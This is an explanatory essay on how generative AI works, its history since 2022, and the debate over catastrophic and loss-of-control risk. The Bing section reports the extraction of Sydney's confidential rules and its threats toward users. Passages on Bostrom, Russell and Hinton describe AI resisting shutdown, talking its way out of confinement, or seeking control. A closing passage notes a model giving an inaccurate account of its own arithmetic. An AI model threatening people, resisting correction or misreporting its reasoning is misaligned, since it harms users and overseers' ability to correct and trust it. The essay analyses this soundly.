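# Generative AI since 2022 and the debate over whether it leads to dangerous systems

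## What are the generative AI products, and how do they work?

Generative AI is software that makes new text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. The request is usually a few sentences of ordinary language, and the result arrives in seconds or minutes. The best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Other services are more specialised, such as Midjourney, which makes pictures. In December 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at about 1.2 billion people a week, roughly one in twelve of whom pay, as Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Use varies widely between countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group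 of experts, estimates it at over half the working-age population in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and under a tenth in many poorer countries.

These products have also revived an old fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who hold that fear and people who dismiss it often both describe the technology as a program that predicts the next word, but they draw opposite conclusions. The description is accurate but leaves out much of how the current products are made.

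Each product is built on a generative model, a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Nearly all generative models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of varying strength. Engineers call these strengths "weights", and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Training a model means adjusting its weights until its output is good. Products also include other software. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters that block some harmful requests and answers.

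### Predicting the next word

A large language model takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary simplified to four words. The model gives each word a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

| Candidate | Score | Probability |
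|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The formula, called softmax, raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all four. For "all", that is 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44.

The program then picks one of the four words at random, weighted by their probabilities. This is like rolling a hundred-sided die on which 1 to 44 means "all", 45 to 77 "the", 78 to 92 "your" and 93 to 100 "that". If the die lands on 30, the program adds "all" to the phrase and runs the whole computation again on "So long and thanks for all", which produces a new list of probabilities. This time it might draw "the", and it continues until it draws a marker that ends the text. Chatbots write every essay, poem and computer program this way. Real vocabularies have far more than four entries, called "tokens",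 which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation or spaces, as Raschka explains in *next token prediction*.

The program draws words at random because, according to Jurafsky and Martin, always taking the likeliest word produces generic and repetitive text. But if it draws strictly by the words' probabilities, odd words turn up often enough to spoil the text, because there are so many of them, even though each is improbable. Developers therefore adjust the draw by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before applying the formula. A temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of "all" to 0.59 and lowers that of "that" to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a chance of 0.95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. The draw is one reason why asking the same question twice can produce two different answers.

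The model answers questions by the same procedure. If its input asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with a cue for an answer, "Charles" should be a very likely next token. After "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" should be very likely too.

### Pretraining

The scores depend on the weights, which start out random. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts them. The developers collect an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and run the network on it. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the program compares them with the token that follows. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next tokens.

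The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right token. If the right token was "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. If it was "that", the penalty is 2.53. An algorithm then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Repeating this over trillions of tokens makes the predictions very good.

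Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with sentences missing their last word. Completing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, naming the author of *A Room of One's Own* requires a fact about Virginia Woolf, and following a list of roses, dahlias and peonies with "flowers" requires knowledge of what they have in common. Models also learn unwelcome patterns from their training text. If "he" usually follows "The professor said that", a model will tend to treat professors as men.

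Most current models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the computation for each token draw on the most relevant earlier tokens. Pretraining a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

### From predictor to assistant

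A freshly pretrained model continues text, which doesn't necessarily help the user. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Post-training* that there are limits to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. Post-training is the collective name for the methods developers use to address those limits.

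Developers usually begin by training the model to predict more text, this time instructions paired with good responses, such as a sentence with its translation or a news story with its summary. After this, the model answers questions instead of adding more text to them.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. In one form, the score comes from people who compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the request is for help with embezzling money, and the raters choose a refusal over an answer that recommends fake expense reports. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers commonly train a second network to predict the raters' choices. This network scores the main model's answers, and training adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.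 This stage contributes much to chatbots' polite, careful manner and to their refusals. The weakness is that ratings reflect what people like, and people sometimes like wrong answers.

The other form relies on problems whose answers a program can check, rather than on opinion. The problem might be a sum with a known result or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model makes many attempts, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer. The model still produces one token at a time, as the description "it only predicts the next word" suggests, but training now rewards any sequence of tokens that ends in a correct solution, rather than a match with what a human wrote.

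Training of this kind produced "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power for every answer and do not always help, because some chains of thought are repetitive or irrelevant.

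### Open weights

A trained model is in effect a very large file of numbers. Some companies keep that file on their own computers and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish the file, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. These "open-weight" models are often called open source, but this is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training data and training code.

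Publishing a model's weights has advantages. A university that could never afford to train a leading model can study one, a hospital can use one without sending patients' records elsewhere, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model to that language. But nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or cut off a customer. Someone who has the weights can also use more training to remove the refusals that post-training added. One partial remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models trained this way resisted harmful retraining ten times as effectively as models with defences added afterwards, though the omission may also remove some useful abilities.

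### Turning noise into pictures

Most image and video generators use another method, called diffusion. During training, a program takes a picture with a caption and mixes random noise into the picture. Each value in the mixture is *a* times the original plus *b* times a random number, with *a*² + *b*² = 1. As *a* falls from 1 to 0, the picture goes from clean to pure static. The network receives the mixture, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. Because the program added the noise, it can measure the error exactly and adjust the weights, much as in pretraining.

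To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static. Suppose the caption is "a red bicycle against a brick wall". The network estimates the noise as if a picture matching that caption were hidden in the static. The program removes part of the estimated noise and passes the result back to the network, typically repeating this tens of times. The early rounds set the layout, such as a reddish mass with a flat surface behind it, and the later rounds add details such as spokes and mortar. The same caption produces a different bicycle when the program starts from different static.

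The caption has a hold on the result because the network trained on pictures together with their captions, and its estimates depend on both. Designers usually tighten that hold. In each round the network makes one estimate with the caption and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without caption + *s* × (estimate with caption − estimate without caption)

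A value of *s* above 1 makes the picture match the caption more closely but makes results somewhat less varied. Many systems do all this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end, which takes far less computing. Video generators clean up the frames of a clip together, so that a face stays the same throughout. Some chatbots now generate pictures token by token instead, the way they write text.

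### The products since 2022

Image generators came first. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August with weights that anyone could download. ChatGPT followed on 30 November. Its model was a refinement of earlier ones that programmers could already use, but being able to simply talk to it was new for most people. GPT-4, a much stronger model, came out in March 2023.

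OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with comparable results on several tests. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google's Veo 3, released in May 2025, made short, realistic video clips with matching speech and sound.

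In 2025 and 2026 the companies turned to agents, which are models that run in a loop and act through software tools. Claude Code, which writes and tests programs, and ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser, were both released in 2025. In December 2026 OpenAI began offering Dots, an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide, as Faisal reported. The strongest models then on sale to the public were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind.

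### What "dangerous" means

The word "dangerous" covers two different worries, misuse and loss of control. In misuse, people who intend harm rely on an AI system for some of the skill they need, for example to make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers. In loss of control, AI systems act outside human control, and people find it hard or impossible to regain it. The danger in this second case comes from what the system itself is disposed to do.

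According to Bengio and colleagues, people would lose control of an AI system only if it were able to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and had been deployed where it had the opportunity. An agent with access to a cloud computing service has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Experts disagree sharply about how likely these conditions are to occur together. Some think it implausible, while others take seriously the possibility that it could lead to human extinction.

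The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger can fail to reduce the other, or make it worse. A model that carried out every instruction would give its users little reason to fear losing control of it, but it would be very useful to a terrorist. Even if a model refused every harmful request, it might still pursue a goal its makers never intended when acting as an agent. The two dangers can also overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

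Risks also differ in scale. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or the breakdown of society. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but humanity recovered. Humanity could not recover from an existential disaster, though in principle such a disaster need not kill many people. For example, people might live on under AI systems that they could never correct or remove. Arguments about misuse mostly concern catastrophes, while arguments about loss of control more often concern existential risk, because in the severe cases people never regain control.

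## Why did these products renew the fear of catastrophe?

People worried about catastrophic AI for decades before ChatGPT. Most of them imagined a system that works out how to reach a goal, as a chess program works out how to win, and then reaches it too skilfully for anyone to stop it. A chatbot that drafts emails doesn't look much like that, but within six months of ChatGPT's release, two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks were publicly warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

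### The fear before 2022

The best-known version of the old fear comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. If its programmers mistakenly gave it the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible, it would convert first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and it would resist any attempt to change its aim. The machine would not need to hate people to do this, since they would simply be in its way.

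In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom separated two ideas behind the story. The "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind just by becoming clever. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is that many final goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and staying in operation. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave an everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

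Bostrom thought that a superintelligence confined to an isolated computer, with only a text channel to the outside, might still talk its keepers into releasing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on these dangers, tested the idea in 2002 by playing the machine in typed conversations, and at least two volunteers agreed to let it out. He kept the transcripts secret, so this is weak evidence.

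In the 2010s, the AI systems that most resembled Bostrom's machine played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, searched many moves ahead and had learned partly by playing against itself, with winning as the only measure of success. It seemed natural to expect a dangerous system to work like AlphaGo but act in the real world instead of a game.

### What language models changed

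Language models undermined part of this picture, most clearly the idea that a machine would take requests too literally. If an office manager asks a chatbot how to get more paperclips, it suggests ordering some, because its training text contains a lot about what people mean by such requests. Bostrom partly foresaw this in 2003, when he suggested that people could use a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request. But a system can understand what people want without being disposed to do it, just as a con artist usually understands the victim very well. After 2022, people worried less that a machine would misread its instructions and more that training might fail to make it follow them.

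A newly pretrained model also has no obvious goal in the world, since pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of the next token. As a safety measure, Bostrom recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal. If that goal were friendly, the machine would have good reason to keep it, because changing it would make the goal harder to achieve. Developers can't write such a goal into a neural network's code. They can only train the network, watch how it behaves and train it again.

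Bostrom had also thought that the last stage, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might take days. But after 2022 the public saw a series of products, each better than the last, which millions of people could try and criticise.

The two theses from 2012 still applied, because they concern any system that pursues goals, and a language model becomes such a system once someone turns it into an agent. The text channel, which Bostrom had discussed as a form of confinement, became a weaker safeguard once hundreds of millions of people ordinarily used AI through it.

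### Abilities that surprised researchers

In 2020, before these products appeared, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed a surprising ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues tested this with word puzzles in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). In one, the model had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" for "succession". GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles with instructions but no examples, 45% with one worked example, and 67% with a longer series of examples. The training text is unlikely to have contained many such artificial puzzles, though Brown and colleagues could not rule it out. However many examples it had, GPT-3 could almost never restore a word that was spelled backwards.

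The same researchers asked about 80 Americans to tell short news articles by GPT-3 from real ones. The participants were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

In 2022 Google published examples of its PaLM model explaining jokes. One joke was about a whale that Google had hired to help its computer chips communicate between "pods", and PaLM correctly explained that a pod is both a group of whales and a cluster of Google's chips. Explaining a joke had seemed to require the kind of understanding that computers lacked. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, later named PaLM's explanations as a turning point, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*.

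Exam results made the progress easier to measure. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, trailed human candidates by about 17% on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave results for dozens of exams. The table shows some of these results as percentiles of human test-takers.

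| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | about 10th | about 90th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| Advanced Placement calculus (BC) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| Advanced Placement English literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces programming contests | below 5th | below 5th |
| AMC 10 school mathematics contest | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |

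OpenAI did not train the model specifically for these exams. A minority of the questions had appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. Post-training made little difference to the scores, which suggests that the model's knowledge came from learning to predict text.

GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam, the most famous of the figures, was too generous. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced it to a comparison with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom were retaking it after failing in July. Compared with July candidates, GPT-4 scored at the 69th percentile overall and around the 48th on the essays (Tech Brew, 2024). Its raw score was still high enough to pass in every American jurisdiction that uses the exam, so the step from failing to passing was real. The lower rows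 of the table better show what GPT-4 mainly lacked, skill at unfamiliar problems that take several steps. The Mathematical Olympiad results of 2025 showed that this weakness did not last.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, described months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. When asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, the model proposed arranging the eggs in a three-by-three square on the book to support the laptop. It also wrote code that drew a recognisable unicorn, although that version had been trained only on text. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. They also reported that it planned poorly and made careless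 arithmetic mistakes. Their method was informal, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had no access to that version of the model.

### The Bing episode

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chat version of its Bing search engine, which was later found to run on GPT-4. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to output its confidential rules, including its internal codename, Sydney, and posted them online. Five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. The reply listed accurate personal details and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The chatbot wrote to the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted the message. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) describes these cases, along with the chatbot's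 declarations of love to Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. The broadcaster GBH (2023) reported that the chatbot had also compared an Associated Press journalist to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

The threats were empty, since Bing could search the web and write text but had no means of blackmailing anyone. They are also poor evidence that the program wanted anything. Microsoft blamed the behavior on sessions of fifteen or more questions, which fits how the models work. A model continues the text it is given, so it tends to prolong an argument once one has started, and the web text it learned from includes many stories in which a threatened computer turns on people.

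The episode is stronger evidence about the developers' control, because Microsoft intended none of this behaviour. Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that users had complained of hostile replies from Sydney months before the launch. Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, told Time that Sydney was "a warning shot". Lazar drew a milder lesson and pointed out that OpenAI had mostly kept ChatGPT out of such scandals, so better training evidently helped.

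### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, partly to retire and partly to speak freely about the danger. For decades he had thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. His view changed when he tried to find a way for brain-like analogue computers to run a large language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts, an effort he described in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*. The attempt led him to conclude that digital computing has an advantage no brain can match.

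The advantage is that a thousand identical copies of a model can each study different material, and engineers can then combine the changes to their weights so that every copy learns from all of it. People have to explain things to each other, and speech carries only about 39 bits of information a second. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton also reckoned that models know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. Hinton added a version of instrumental convergence, arguing that a system able to set its own subgoals will identify gaining control as a useful one, because control helps with almost every other goal.

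The argument about copying concerns what digital systems could become. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that GPT-4 did not learn from experience, so its copies had nothing to share from their millions of conversations until the next round of training. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton thought chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people, but did not think they were yet.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, had read Russell's book in draft and accepted its argument without changing course. Human-level AI then seemed "decades to centuries away", and the systems in Bengio's laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recounts that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found plenty, but within a month or two its command of language outweighed them.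 Then GPT-4 showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had expected to require new ideas, although its design had probably changed little apart from more computing power and longer training or better data. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

The other influence was AutoGPT, a free program from the spring of 2023 that let GPT-4 pursue a goal on the internet. It rarely achieved much, but Bengio thought it showed how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent, at a time when nobody knew how to guarantee control of a capable agent.

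Neither scientist had run an experiment that showed a danger. They had changed their forecasts after seeing one unexpected advance, and such forecasts have often been wrong in both directions. Still, the new view was unwelcome to them, which is to their credit. Bengio writes that doubting a life's work is uncomfortable, and warns that bias may affect people on every side of the dispute, including himself.

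### The letter and the statement

In March 2023, Bengio and others signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wanted developers and independent experts to use the time to agree on safety rules. As evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cited OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market.

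The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of its most prominent signatories, launched a new AI company that July.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350 people working in AI.

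The sentence's brevity helped it attract signatories, but it left out nearly everything that people disagree about, without giving a probability, date or mechanism or proposing a policy. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and had second thoughts within two days. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he worried about AI systems that control physical machinery, but expected new dangers to become visible long before they became catastrophic, and resolved to stop signing group statements.

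### The first replies

The most prominent dissenter was the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta. He called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). LeCun agreed that machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years off. He compared the demand for safety plans to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later made turbojets very reliable. He called the idea that machines would take over "a projection of human nature on machines", and argued that they would run in a data centre with an off switch and that people would not build a design they found unsafe.

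The turbojet comparison is fair about timing, since it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. The charge of projection doesn't apply to Bostrom's version of the fear, which doesn't assume that AI has human drives. Bostrom warned against imagining AI as humanlike, and argued that pursuing a goal, whatever it is, would give a system reason to resist being switched off. LeCun's confidence that people would decline to build an unsafe system depends on their recognising the danger in time and on their rivals declining too. Hinton thought competition between companies, and between the United States and China, made such restraint unlikely.

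*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper, compared language models to parrots because they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. The pause letter cited the paper in its own support, but Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds". They argued that such language exaggerates what the programs can do and treats them as responsible for outcomes that companies bring about. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products, and they regarded the letter as a distraction from exploited workers, data theft and the concentration of power.

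Gebru and colleagues are right that responsibility belongs to the builders, but that leaves open whether the systems can act in ways their builders never chose. The law can hold a dog's owner responsible for a bite the owner never chose.

### The argument in five premises

The warnings of 2023 rarely came as a formal argument, but most of them rest on five premises:

1. General training on a very large body of data produces broad abilities, including some that the developers did not specifically aim for.
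2. These abilities keep growing.
3. People can make the models into agents, which act for long periods with little supervision.
4. Some of these agents will serve people who intend harm, or will pursue aims that nobody intended.
5. Safeguards, laws and society's other defences do not keep up.

If all five premises hold, the present products are a step toward dangerous systems. Each premise depends on the ones before it, so modest disagreements about each can compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given those before it, should think there is about a 33% chance that all five hold. At 50% for each, the chance is about 3%. The argument about misuse can work without the third premise, since a chatbot that only gives advice might still help someone make a weapon.

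Hinton and Bengio consider the whole chain a serious possibility. The company heads who signed the May statement presumably accept most of it too, but by continuing to build, they are in effect betting against the fifth premise, since they expect careful developers to produce adequate safeguards in time. Schneier's expectation of early warnings also counts against that premise, as does the view that AI is an ordinary technology that will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

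Other people doubt the fourth premise. Some think post-training already makes models do roughly what their makers intend, and will keep doing so. Others doubt that models give criminals much they couldn't get from a search engine and a textbook. LeCun rejects the part of the fourth premise about unintended aims, and his turbojet analogy leads him to reject the fifth premise too. He also rejects the second premise for language models, and expects human-level AI to need a different design.

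Gebru and colleagues accept that AI serves harmful ends and that regulation lags behind, though they see the wrongdoers mostly as companies. They dispute the first step of the argument, that these programs have broad abilities. In their view, the programs largely just appear to have them, because people read meaning into fluent text that was produced without any.

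## Do the models represent the world, or only imitate their training data?

Gebru and colleagues drew on an older argument about what a program can learn from text alone when they objected to talk of "powerful digital minds". If that argument is right, the models' exam results and explanations of jokes in 2022 and 2023 are poor evidence of what they could do in an unfamiliar situation, and the first premise of the case for danger is weak.

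People usually argue about whether models "understand", but there is no agreed test for understanding. It is easier to investigate whether a network has an internal state that corresponds to something its text or pictures are about, such as the position of the pieces in a game, and whether its output depends on that state. Researchers call such a state a representation, and they call a connected set of representations that captures how some part of the world works a "world model". A model that purely imitated its training data would have only a huge stock of patterns in words or pixels.

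### The octopus and the parrot

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a program trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers use them to convey, which concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place.

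The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to sound like B. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to praise messages with similar wording, so it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, because A reads meaning into the reply. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has no suitable reply to copy. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!"

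Bender and Koller thought more text would not help, because people always have new things to say about a changing world. They argued similarly that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, could not work out a program's output if it never observed what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that much of this code comes with tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed, but thought a model could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

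That reply looks weaker now. Web text is full of such pairings, including questions with answers and code with its output, and a network trained to predict the next token does better if it uses them, whether or not anyone points them out. Current chatbots also give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute the argument, because people have written a great deal about bears, while the octopus had never intercepted a message about one. But Bender and Koller exempted systems that learn from text paired with pictures, or from signals of whether a message succeeded. Today's leading products train on captioned images and on problems whose answers a program checks, so the strict form of the argument no longer covers them.

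*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender and Gebru wrote with two colleagues, went further and denied that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Researchers can look inside a network to check whether it contains a model of some part of the world.

### A board inside a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran the best-known test of whether models represent the world or only imitate their training data. They used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc can change colour many times during a game.

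Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3", with no board, colours or rules, and the model learned to predict the next entry. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without games that open with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

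To check whether the network represented the board, they then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to guess from the numbers passing through the middle of the first network whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. Similar probes on a network with random weights were wrong on about 26%.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues tested whether changing the board inside the model would change its predictions. They adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour, and left the list of moves alone. If the model relied only on the list, its predictions should have stayed the same, but they changed to fit the altered board. Measured against that board, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and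 legal moves missed, while the old predictions would have averaged 2.68. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the model could have had no examples to copy.

The parrot description is wrong for Othello, at least. The model, trained only on moves, developed an internal representation of the board and used it. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that this representation was also simpler to read than Li and colleagues had thought, because the model recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

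Later work has complicated these results. In 2024 other researchers reported that an Othello model computes its board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, where a person would apply one general rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether such models use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained the model briefly on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had trained on 20 million games scored 0.70, and one without that training scored 0.71.

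The models tended to confuse boards that differ but allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to draw the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the board it drew still allowed the correct legal moves. Training on prediction had rewarded tracking only enough of the board to choose the next move. The earlier training was still useful for other tasks. When asked which colour had more discs, the transformer trained on games was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the one that had not been.

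### Tracing a rhyme and a sum

Othello models are tiny, and a chatbot's internal state can't be checked against a game board. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed look so far inside a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in a network is usually involved in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a substitute network with 30 million units, called features, that more often correspond to one recognisable concept each. They traced which features influence which, then tested their account by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the real model.

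Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers found features for Texas active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model identifies the state first, rather than only recalling a memorised answer.

In their most surprising case, the model received a line of verse ending in "grab it" and wrote a rhyming second line about hunger "like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. Since it generates one word at a time, they expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers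 suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They inserted planned words in 25 poems, and the new line ended with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Although the model outputs one word at a time, it is therefore misleading to say that it "only predicts the next word", because its computation can take account of a word several steps ahead.

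Addition gave a more mixed result. Given 36 + 59, the model follows two paths in parallel. One estimates the total at about 92, and the other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. The feature for "6 plus 9" also turned up in texts that contain no sum, which a memorised table of sums would not easily explain. In a list of references, it helped to predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped that feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction became 1998.

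But when the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. This explanation imitated what people write about addition, while the model had done the arithmetic with a procedure it had not copied from any text. So the same model can imitate and compute within a single conversation, and its own account doesn't show which it is doing.

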